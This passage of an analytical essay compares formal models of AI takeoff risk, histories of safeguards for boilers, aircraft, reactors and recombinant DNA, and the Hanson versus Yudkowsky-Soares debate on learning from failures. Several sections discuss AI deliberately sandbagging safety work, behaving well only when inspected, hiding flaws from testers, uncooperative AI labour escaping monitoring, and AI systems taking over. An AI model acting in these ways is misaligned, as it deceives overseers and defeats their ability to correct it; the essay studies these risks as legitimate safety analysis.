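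*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* critiques an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which had a somewhat different hazard function, and finds its conclusions "not very robust" to other plausible assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, so faster growth raises the chance of extinction. The parameter that saves humanity in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, how quickly extra consumption loses its value, has a different effect in the 2025 model. When that value falls quickly, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much growth the AI would bring, and mostly prefers not to build it.

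No single planner makes these decisions, either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the market is large enough, the firms race to build human-level AI even though each expects to be worse off by achieving it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result, and they say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

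Clancy (2023) asks a similar question about biology in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it also brings forward a "time of perils" in which many more people can engineer viruses. If the perils could kill people but not end civilisation, faster science is worth it unless they kill more than about 0.15 percent of the population a year, and forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants were well below that. If civilisation could end, the answer depends on whose forecasts one trusts. Clancy's estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times higher when based on the tournament's subject experts than when based on its superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions. Clancy also describes how acceleration could do harm by bringing forward a danger but not the defence against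 it. In this scenario, a philanthropist speeds up academic biology, and with it a biological weapon, while the AI that might have supplied a defence comes from separate laboratories and arrives no sooner.

### The safety tax

During a takeoff, how a society's researchers divide their effort matters more than how rich the society is. In *Safety tax functions* (October 2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to describe this division. He defined the safety tax as S divided by C, where C is all the effort that has gone into making a technology capable and S is all the safety effort needed by that point to keep it safe. A tax of 10 percent requires one unit of safety work for every ten of capability work, or about 9 percent of the two combined. The tax can exceed 100 percent.

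The safety tax changes as the technology advances. Some problems need solving only once, as with fire-resistant materials, which still work in taller buildings. Others, such as computer security, need constant attention because each advance opens new weaknesses. Most technologies have both kinds of problem, so Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to start low, peak while people are still working out how to be safe, and then settle at the level needed for routine protection. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to take the necessary precautions, followed by how suddenly the peak comes and how long it lasts.

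The suddenness matters because C and S are running totals. Suppose a laboratory has put 100 units of work into capability and 5 into safety, which has been enough. Its next system will take another 10 units of capability work, and at that level the tax is 20 percent. The laboratory now needs 22 units of safety work in total, so it must do 17 more. For a while, 63 percent of its new work has to go to safety, although the tax is only 20 percent.

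For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects risk to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as able as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build up power of their own or run a rival laboratory, and people still hold the physical power. By the time of strong superintelligence, somewhat weaker systems will have worked out much of the theory of how to make such minds safe. In between, AI can already do enormous harm, and the safety methods are unfinished. The claim about strong superintelligence assumes that people get through this middle period and that the methods developed during it carry over to whatever kind of AI comes next.

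AI also differs from most dangerous technologies in that it can speed up research on its own capability and safety. The safety tax therefore depends on how much AI speeds up each. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, a laboratory that used to spend 10 percent as much on safety as on capability must now spend 50 percent as much to keep the same ratio of results. If the two speed-ups are swapped, it needs to spend only 2 percent as much.

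Cotton-Barratt thinks such gaps will be widest in the same middle period. Before it, human speed limits both kinds of research, and after it, AI can do any kind, so the balance depends on where people direct it. He suspects that capability research will be easier to automate early because its results are easier to score. Researchers can test whether a program runs faster, but judging whether a system is safe may require careful reasoning about questions that nobody can yet test. Finding out which kind of research AI is speeding up more requires measurement.

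Cotton-Barratt drew his curve by hand and does not claim much confidence in it. He also lists factors that a single ratio leaves out, including safety work that can begin only once a certain capability exists and work that takes time however much effort goes into it. Leaving these out is a serious problem when modeling a fast takeoff, which could end before a long safety study does.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

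In the fourth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same contest as two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that makes AI better. In the safety loop, people do safety work with AI they can already use safely, which lets them safely use more capable AI for further safety work. The "safety range" is his term for the capabilities people can handle safely at a given moment, and people lose control if the best AI systems move outside it.

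Carlsmith defines safety work broadly. Besides contributing to alignment research, AI could help people measure how dangerous a system is, strengthen cybersecurity, speed up vaccine development, or negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. The safety loop can therefore succeed either by widening the safety range faster than capability grows or by making people better at holding capability back.

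His essay has diagrams but no equations, so the numbers here are made up to illustrate the comparison. Suppose the safety range starts at twice the capability of the best system, capability doubles every six months, and the range doubles every twelve. Capability then overtakes the range after a year. If AI doubles the speed of both, this happens after six months, and if it doubles the speed of capability research alone, after four. To prevent this, the range must grow at least as fast as capability, so AI help with safety research is not enough if capability research gets the same help.

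Carlsmith pays particular attention to a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot yet take power from humanity, given the precautions in place. The sweet spot exists only if AI becomes that useful before it becomes that dangerous. Better precautions widen it by raising the capability at which AI could take over. Different tasks may also have different sweet spots, since AI might be good at helping people coordinate before it is any good at alignment research. If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, that time is most useful in the sweet spot, so some proposals would save a pause for it. Carlsmith also sees a weakness in waiting, because others have good reason to doubt a developer who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment.

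Some people deny that a comparable safety loop exists. They think AI will remain unhelpful for alignment research, or unsafe to use for it, until humans make radical progress on alignment themselves. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, doubt that even human researchers can make that progress without enhanced abilities. Developing those abilities would probably take a long time, so it would call for something like a sustained global pause. If these sceptics are right, only the loop that makes AI more capable will run during a takeoff.

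Carlsmith can point to AI that already does useful safety work, such as grading outputs during training, labelling parts of neural networks and checking other systems' reasoning for signs of cheating. But these examples don't establish a loop, in which each system's help makes the next, more capable system safe enough to use for further safety work. He names several things that could break the loop: people may fail to draw out good work or to recognise it, AI may do safety work badly on purpose, and systems able to help may already be too dangerous to use. He still considers it foolish to give up in advance on the most powerful tool available. But he concedes to objectors that he expects disaster if the problem is fairly hard, capability research gets abundant AI labour while safety research does not, and nobody holds capability back.

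### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a quantitative model of such a race, written mainly by David Johnston. It divides the AI labour used to build more AI into two kinds. Cooperative labour makes the next generation easier to oversee and correct, and tends to pass on that tendency. Uncooperative labour does the opposite, and is defined as labour that a sufficiently mature audit would flag in hindsight. The model classifies labour by task rather than by system, so a system that behaves uncooperatively in 5 percent of its tasks adds 5 percent of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

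Let A be the amount of AI labour and H the amount of human labour, which stays fixed. The uncooperative share of AI labour is q_u, the cooperative share is q_c = 1 − q_u, and q_h = H/A is human labour relative to AI labour. At each moment the model works out how much new uncooperative labour appears:

G = k_c q_c + k_h q_h + k_u q_u

F_u = (1 − O) × G

The coefficients k_c and k_h are leakage, the rates at which cooperative AI and humans produce uncooperative AI by accident. The coefficient k_u is the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself, with 1 meaning as well as cooperative labour does. G is therefore the uncooperative labour that would appear if nobody fixed anything. O is the fraction of it that developers have both found and fixed, and F_u is what remains. Total new labour is

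F = q_c + q_h + k_u q_u − d × O × G

where d is the fraction of the intercepted labour that fixes destroy instead of turning to cooperative use. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production:

change in q_u = r × (F_u/F − q_u)

The turnover rate r is 1.75 and reflects how often new models replace old ones. The change is measured per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, and one unit passes each time AI labour multiplies by about 2.7.

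Finally, O depends on three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour:

O = s / (b + s + e)

Here b is misbehaviour that developers have documented but not yet fixed, s is misbehaviour they have fixed, and e is everything their monitoring does not cover. The stocks change as follows:

change in b = F_m/F − ρb − b

change in s = ρb − s

change in e = F_e/F − e

F_m is the new monitoring coverage that humans and cooperative AI produce, and ρ is the rate at which developers fix what they have found. F_e is the new area that monitoring does not cover. It grows with automation, because there is more to monitor, and with the uncooperative share. The last term in each line reflects how each stock shrinks relative to total labour as that total grows.

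EleutherAI starts the model with 5 percent of AI labour uncooperative and humans contributing five times as much as AI. Leakage is 0.062 for both, and k_u is 1. With these central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, above the group's 10 percent threshold for a high-risk path. It stops there because uncooperative production is then also a quarter of total production. At that share, leakage supplies about 0.05 and self-reproduction 0.25, which add up to 0.30. Fixes intercept roughly 19 percent of that, leaving 0.24 out of total production of 0.96.

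Most of the uncooperative labour at that point comes from existing uncooperative labour, and leakage alone would hold the share at only about 5 percent. Leakage still has a large effect, because self-reproduction multiplies whatever leaks in. Any one of these changes would bring the long-run share below 10 percent:

| Quantity | Change that brings the share below 10% |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | About half the central estimate |
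| Self-reproduction of uncooperative labour | Below 0.7 instead of 1 |
| Monitoring effort | About three times as much |
| Rate of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

The upper two changes would mostly be good luck, but people can pay for the lower two. Faster fixing alone cannot bring the share below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found. Improving only the human inputs, such as the leakage from human developers, has no lasting effect, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

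In 35 percent of the runs with randomly drawn inputs, the share ends below 10 percent. The failing runs are smooth, but some are quick. EleutherAI measures their speed from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. Parity comes about a year after the model's start. The central path crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to pass 20 percent. Among runs that end above 20 percent, the median run passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter pass it within about five months and the fastest tenth at around parity, while the slowest quarter take more than three years. These times assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

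Observed misbehaviour gives some warning of a bad outcome. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35 percent to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher at parity than today, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. But every good path in the sample has a bad counterpart that looks almost the same from outside.

In the model, a fast takeoff passes through the same sequence of shares as a slow one, but in less time. If this is right, the length of a takeoff has no bearing on whether control survives it, which would surprise most people who worry about fast takeoffs. The result depends on the assumption that everything scales with AI labour, including monitoring and fixing, and EleutherAI's own estimate of the fix rate shows how much that assumption matters. In the audits that Anthropic publishes with its models, known kinds of misbehaviour halve in about four months. Dividing the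 five-month doubling time of AI labour by this figure gives the central ρ of about 1.27. If AI labour doubled every month while fixes still took four, ρ would be about 0.25, and with everything else unchanged the uncooperative share would rise until it took over completely.

EleutherAI acknowledges other weaknesses in the model. The most important is the assumption that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems. Most of today's does not, although the group expects more of it to do so in future. If only a tenth does, the uncooperative share ends at around 1.5 percent instead of 25. Other simplifications are too optimistic. The model holds self-reproduction and leakage constant, although leakage may rise as systems pursue more ambitious goals. Allowing both to vary over time cuts the proportion of good outcomes from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. To represent the AI 2027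 scenario, the group set leakage at 0.9 and found that monitoring and fixing would each have to become 30 times as productive to keep the uncooperative share just above 10 percent.

The model also keeps policy fixed, even when there is bad news, and assumes fixes never affect cooperative labour by mistake. It becomes unreliable once the uncooperative share is large. The 25 percent figure is best read as "well above 10 percent", and even that depends on how much misbehaviour propagates.

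### Common ground and guesswork

In each of these models, someone has to give up consumption, research time or computing power to get protection, and the outcome depends on how much they give up compared with what goes into capability. A moderate change in one quantity can also reverse the result. Halving the leakage does this in EleutherAI's model, and γ crossing 1 does it in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

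The models disagree about speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, acceleration makes survival more likely as long as everything accelerates together. In EleutherAI's, it makes no difference, and in Carlsmith's, slowing down at the right moment is valuable. The disagreement is mostly about which processes take a fixed amount of time however fast technology advances. A planner whose safety policy works the day she adopts it has no reason to fear speed, and neither does a laboratory whose fixes always keep pace with its AI. None of the models includes the time it takes to install safeguards, and including it would count against speed in all of them.

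The economist Li Gan's model shows what happens when protection does take months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the monthly hazard of losing control of AI as

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running a system of a given capability, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research builds up S month by month. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, including its 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over that time. To bring the final system under a ceiling of about 5 percent a month, safety knowledge has to cut its hazard by a factor of 57. Even with every chip in the laboratory working on safety, that takes at least 17.2 months. Moving from 5 percent of the computing power to all of it speeds up learning only 2.7 times, because of diminishing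 returns. If development may run at most a year late, so that it lasts 30 months in all, no policy can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan supposes.

Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, and from the further assumption that such a regime is equivalent to a year's pause. The other models rest on similar foundations:

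| Model | Quantity that decides the outcome | Basis for its value |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How quickly extra consumption loses value | Macroeconomic estimates, mostly above 1 |
| Safety tax | Which kind of research AI speeds up more | No value; a curve drawn by hand |
| Carlsmith | Whether a safety loop exists and can keep up | No value; argument |
| EleutherAI | Leakage and self-reproduction | Leakage inferred from audits and monitoring data; self-reproduction set at 1 for want of evidence |
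| Gan | Productivity of safety research | Forecasters' judgements |

Only the economists' entry, which concerns how people value money, comes from an established body of measurement. The exponents for how technology raises danger and how spending lowers it are illustrative. EleutherAI starts its leakage estimate from observations that put visible misbehaviour at roughly 1 to 5 percent. To estimate the true rate, the group has to guess what fraction of misbehaviour people see, and it considers anything from 30 to 90 percent plausible. It then assumes that today's level is already in balance and that AI developers will leak at the same rate as human ones. In its random runs, leakage from AI ranges from 0.006, where cooperative AI almost never produces an uncooperative successor by accident, to 0.95, where it nearly always does.

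## Technologies made safe through experience of accidents

Formal models of AI takeoff depend on guesses, largely because nobody has experienced a takeoff. But people have lived through the arrival of many other dangerous technologies. From these cases, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people usually learn to control a technology only when they have concrete examples of it. If he is right, most early work on controlling AI is wasted, and the sensible policy is to wait.

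### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, observes that controlling a tool usually depends on the tool's details, so people in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagined asking people of that time to found a research field on nuclear war. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it.

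He accepts that people sometimes invent controls in the abstract, or by experimenting with small test versions. But he writes, in an essay reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, that most controls come from watching how typical real versions behave. Late changes are harder because design features become entrenched, but people can still make them if control matters enough. He also expects innovations in controlling software to speed up roughly as fast as innovations in making it more effective, which is in effect a forecast of co-development.

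In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that waiting also lets invested money grow, so that it pays for far more analysis later. At 5 percent a year, a sum grows about 130-fold in a century but only by about 60 percent in ten years, so the gain depends on how long the wait is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which made saving look like a very good deal.

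Hanson allows an exception for "lumpy" progress, in which a few big jumps account for most of the gains. Suppose advanced AI will arrive in a single jump, at an unpredictable date that is two centuries away on average. It then has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year, and people have to finish the work on controlling it before it arrives. Hanson agrees that this would be a reason to start now, but he thinks it is a poor description of how technology develops. He told AI Impacts that in every academic field the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. The performance of the best locomotive available has also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, was a lump, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that even the industrial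 revolution was fast without being lumpy.

Hanson claims that control requires examples. This is weaker than claiming that it requires accidents, because an example can teach people something before it hurts anyone. In *AI Risk, Again*, written in March 2023, he thought it was too early to learn much about future AI, and recommended working on control once there were "concrete fielded systems" to learn from. Companies now use AI agents for real work, so researchers who study how those agents misbehave are doing roughly what he recommended.

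### Four facts about each case

The same four facts about each past technology are enough to test Hanson's claim: when the danger first became real, when somebody invented the safeguard, when the safeguard came into common use, and how much harm happened in between. The dates give each safeguard's installation time and, if it works, the rough length of the window of vulnerability.

It also matters whether the technology could have worked without the safeguard. A car is useless without steering, so steering arrived with the car, while airbags came later. Counting steering as evidence that safeguards arrive in time would make the record look much better than it is.

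### Steam boilers

The French physicist Denis Papin fitted a safety valve to a pressure cooker around 1680, more than a century before high-pressure steam engines came into use. The valve lets steam escape when the pressure gets too high. But on 8 September 1803 the boiler of a high-pressure engine exploded at Greenwich. According to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. The engine's designer, Richard Trevithick, responded by fitting two valves to later boilers, one of them beyond the operator's control.

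In 1817 a British parliamentary committee recommended two safety valves on every boiler, along with inspections and tests. An American city council appointed a panel that could not work out why boilers exploded, but it also recommended testing and a second valve, which owners would keep locked. The state legislature ignored the panel's proposals, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

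The historian Louis Hunter estimated that about 3,270 people died in American steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months (*Steamboat Act of 1852*). Even then, the people who had to use a safeguard could resist it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a revolt by steamboat engineers against a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced under the new law.

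Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, assembled new data on explosions, deaths and river traffic. The 1838 law did not sharply reduce explosions, but the 1852 law did at first. Boilers had already been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, before either law. The federal government may have done more good by carrying out and spreading boiler research than by regulation.

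This supports Hanson, since builders and operators were learning from use. However, total deaths can rise even as each mile gets safer, if people travel many more miles. The risk per mile matters to a passenger deciding whether to board, but the total number of accidents matters more if a single accident could be a catastrophe for everyone.

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* left Vicksburg with probably more than 2,000 passengers, mostly released Union prisoners, although its legal capacity was 376. Workers had just patched its boiler with a thinner plate. The boiler exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people probably died. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson 2013) describes how the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866 to insure boilers on condition that it could inspect them. This gave owners a reason to pay for safety, and Hanson hopes liability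 insurance will do much the same for AI.

But most owners were slow to change, and the number of boilers grew. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in March 1881, reported 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States the previous year. In March 1905 an old backup boiler destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier. After a second factory explosion in 1906, Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914, and most states later made it law.

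By about 1970 boiler explosions had almost disappeared in the United States, even though steam pressures in power stations had risen to about 160 atmospheres, from no more than about ten in the nineteenth century. Thomson credits better steel, welding, operation and inspection, and a better understanding of how metal breaks. The safety valve had existed all along, but it could not protect a boiler with a hidden crack or a bad repair, and for a long time nobody could make every owner maintain one properly.

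### Aircraft

An aeroplane is useless if its pilot can't steer it, so no law was needed to make builders work on control. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after losing control in the air, and the Wright brothers focused mainly on control. They solved the problem with gliders by 1902, a year before they added an engine.

Other flight hazards took longer. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up in the same way, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it burst, which showed that metal fatigue was the cause. People may fix the wrong thing after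 a first accident, so it can take more than one to learn what needs fixing.

Automatic collision warnings took decades to reach airliners. The first collision between two airliners, over northern France in 1922, killed seven people. In 1956 a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128. By then engineers had worked out that a warning system could estimate the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two aircraft ten kilometres apart and closing at 900 kilometres an hour have 40 seconds left. Engineers took until the 1980s to make such a system reliable enough for airliners. Two more American collisions, in 1978 and 1986, killed another 226 people before Congress made it compulsory. Large American airliners had it by the end of 1993.

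Even after collision-warning devices were installed in aircraft, they depended on crews trusting them. In 2002, two aircraft with working devices collided over Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while their device was signalling a climb.

### Nuclear reactors

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, with its safeguards already in place. Cadmium rods absorbed neutrons to control the chain reaction. One physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and other men stood ready to pour a cadmium solution over the reactor.

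The team had no reactor accidents to learn from, because no one had built a reactor before. But they had measured how neutrons behaved in a long series of smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction, and their theory was good enough to predict what a bigger pile would do. This is a strong case of getting control right in advance, but a special one, because a reactor cannot run steadily without control rods.

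Reactors remained dangerous even with control rods. In 1961, three operators of a small US Army reactor in Idaho died after one of them pulled its main control rod too far out by hand. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the rods worsened the accident because their graphite ends briefly strengthened the reaction.

A containment building adds to the cost of a reactor and is meant to keep radioactive material inside if the core fails. Large reactors first ran in 1944. American engineers built the first containment buildings in the early 1950s, and American power stations had them almost from the start. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the building kept nearly all the radioactive material in. Soviet designers did not give Chernobyl-type reactors a full containment building, and the explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. Containment can also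 fail, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

Some people added safeguards before an accident forced them to. Britain's Windscale reactors released their cooling air through chimneys, and the physicist John Cockcroft insisted during construction that the chimneys have filters. Colleagues called them "Cockcroft's Folly". When one reactor caught fire in 1957, the filters trapped much of the radioactive dust but let through most of the iodine.

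In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson objects that regulations inspired by nuclear nightmares have prevented most of nuclear power's potential for 70 years. He fears that AI regulation might similarly stop progress, not just slow it down. That is a serious loss, and it bears on how much protection to require, but it does not show that people could have learned what they needed without the containment buildings.

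### Precautions without a disaster

People developed locks for nuclear weapons because they imagined a disaster. In the early years of the atomic age, the United States often stored bombs' nuclear cores separately. In the later 1950s, newer designs sealed the core inside, which made the weapons quicker to use but also easier to use without permission. Some of these sealed weapons were on European allies' aircraft.

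Members of Congress toured these sites in late 1960 and found very little to stop an allied pilot from using an American bomb without authorisation. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, had been working on a lock that would open only with a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. American missile submarines got a comparable system only in the 1990s. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. The locks may be the reason, but there were also no unauthorised explosions during long periods without them, so luck or military discipline may explain much of this record.

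Biologists also took precautions early. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses, one of them a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents. Berg had planned to put the result into a common gut bacterium but held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories everywhere to suspend the experiments the group found most worrying. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed facilities. They also wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in June 1976.

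No known outbreak came from recombinant DNA research, and regulators began to relax the rules within a few years. But later experience suggested that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than people had feared. Asilomar shows that scientists can adopt safeguards before an accident, but it is weaker evidence that those safeguards would have prevented one. Adopting them was also easier because relatively few laboratories could do the work and many depended on public grants.

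### Needed to work, or an added cost

| Safeguard | Danger first real | Invented | Common | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering for aircraft | 1890s | By 1902 | With powered flight | Deaths of a few glider pilots |
| Control rods | 1942 | 1942 | 1942 | None |
| Safe boilers | 1803 | Valve about 1680; national code 1914 | Twentieth century | Thousands of deaths |
| Airliner collision warning | 1922 | 1950s in principle, 1980s in practice | 1993 in the US | 354 deaths in three US collisions alone |
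| Reactor containment | 1944 | Early 1950s | Around 1960 in the US; never on Chernobyl's type | Windscale and Chernobyl releases |
| Nuclear weapon locks | Late 1950s | About 1960 | 1960s in Europe; 1990s on US submarines | No known unauthorised use |
| Recombinant DNA rules | 1972 | 1974–75 | 1976 | None known |

Steering and control rods arrived on time because nobody could use the technology without them. The other safeguards were not needed for operation. Boiler safety and collision warnings became common only after many deaths. The locks and the DNA rules came into use within a few years, when a president or a funding agency could impose them on a fairly small group.

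Hanson's favourite examples of AI control are mostly of the first kind. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he describes an AI system that a taxi firm uses to schedule its cars. If it stops sending cars to where passengers are waiting, the firm will quickly notice and replace it. That is true, because the system would then be useless to the firm. But the firm has less reason to notice if the system works well but is easy to hijack, or if it behaves well only because it expects inspection. Protecting against those faults costs money and doesn't improve the service for current passengers.

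Hanson answers that owners would suffer from a loss of control and so have an incentive to prevent it. He compares such a loss to a coup in which managers stop obeying a firm's owners. Where bystanders could get hurt, he would extend liability and require insurance. Boiler insurance shows that this can help, though explosions continued for a century after it began. Liability also works only if somebody is left to sue and someone can pay for the damage.

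### When the first failure might be the last

After every accident in these cases, almost everyone in the world was still alive to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this would not be true of the first serious failure of a superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the development of AI into the period before AI systems can kill everyone or resist correction, which they call "Before", and the period "After". In their account, developers can test their alignment methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

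Their example is a co-worker called Bob whom somebody wants to make dictator of the country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is not a good test, because the townspeople can still throw him out, and his good behavior while he lacks power tells people little about what he will do when he has it. Developers could try to fool an AI system into believing it has a chance to take over, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they need to worry about. Applying the test's results to the more capable system would require a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory.

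Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as designers of space probes have done, if they understand very well what they are building. Fermi's reactor is another example, because he could measure small piles and calculate how a large one would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no comparable understanding of their systems.

Learning from accidents depends on surviving them. Suppose people need 20 serious accidents to learn how to make AI safe, and each has a 5 percent chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of surviving all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Boiler accidents had no chance of being unrecoverable for society, so it could survive thousands of them.

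Hanson's *AI Risk, Again* replies that such a sudden leap would require several unlikely things at once. One small group would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it while its system grew. The system would have to coordinate its own enormous operations, have its own goals, and become badly misaligned after behaving well in testing, without its owners noticing in time. The nearest precedents are the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each may have begun with a single innovation, but in each case large parts of the world grew together. He expects the next such transition to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to find alignment problems.

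The cases in the table suggest that a decade is less time than it seems. Collision warnings took nearly 40 years to go from a working principle to compulsory use, and boiler inspection took about as long to go from the first specialist insurer to strict state rules. The DNA rules took only four years, but they applied to a small profession that had already agreed to stop. Software is quicker to change than boilers, so AI developers may introduce safeguards faster, but they would still need to know which changes to make.

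*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from March 2023, disputes Hanson's comparison of thinking about AI today with trying in 1500 to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. It agrees that both tasks are hard, but argues that nobody in 1500 expected the thing they had to control within a decade or two, or expected to die if they failed. In the comments, a defender of Hanson's view objects that an AI system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed its early growth, since it was not yet superintelligent. Another commenter answers that companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run that crossed a threshold.

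Other sceptics expect plenty of warning. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines long before any truly dangerous ones, and really grumpy machines before those. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing nuclear and space accidents but not all the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. In the discussion that followed, one side argues that there will be many versions of an AI called Bob, each with a bigger job than the last. If these versions had hidden aims, some would reveal them while still too weak to do much damage. If people still failed, this side argues, they would have had "many shots and missed them all".

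That is a good reply to the claim that nothing useful can be learned Before, but the main difficulty remains that someone can fix every visible failure and still miss the one that appears only when a takeover could succeed. A misaligned system might deliberately hide its flaws from an inspector, which a boiler cannot do. The sceptics find it hard to believe that a system would hide its aims perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else. The history of boilers and aircraft cannot settle this, because none of those machines could respond to being tested.

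Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion does not depend on a sudden leap. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they write that their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". AI might improve over many years while people give it increasing power. A group of AI systems could eventually take the planet's resources for themselves, and the outcome would depend on whether any of them cared about people. Slow progress gives researchers more time to find a solution but does not produce one. A response to *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* points out that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also worries about AI coups, even though he does not expect lumpy progress.

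People can see a long series of failures and still respond slowly, as they did with steamboats. Two valves and regular testing were already listed as remedies in 1817, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one critic proposes that before developers build more capable systems, they should get today's systems to almost never delete a user's code, lie in their written reasoning or give help they should refuse. Another participant worries that even this could mislead researchers, who may count a falling failure rate as progress while the cause of the failures remains.

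## Historical races between attackers and defenders

Engineers who learned why boilers burst could rely on the lesson, because inspecting metal doesn't change the reasons it cracks. An attacker, however, studies the defence and targets its weakest point. Defenders can therefore infer little from past incidents about where the next one will come from, and they have to cover whatever the attacker might choose.

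Suppose a system can fail in five equally likely ways, each of which does 100 units of damage if nothing limits it. Safeguards cut the damage by 90 percent for four of the five and do nothing about the fifth. If the failures are accidents, they cost 28 units on average. An informed attacker picks the fifth way every time, and each attack costs 100. If hᵢ is the damage from failure i, dᵢ the fraction that safeguards prevent and pᵢ the chance that an accident takes that form, then

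average accident = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)

informed attack = the largest hᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)

We could not use years of records showing an average of 28 to predict what would happen on the day somebody decided to attack. Still, a defence that an attacker can avoid may be worth having, because the attacker's next-best option may do less damage.

### Bombers and radar

In June 1917 German bombers attacked London in daylight and killed 162 people. Britain put its guns and fighters under one commander. After the defenders turned back two raids in August, the bombers switched to attacking at night. In *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, a study of British fighter defence up to 1940, Alexander calls this combined defence the first integrated air defence system and shows that the Royal Air Force (RAF) kept developing it between the wars.

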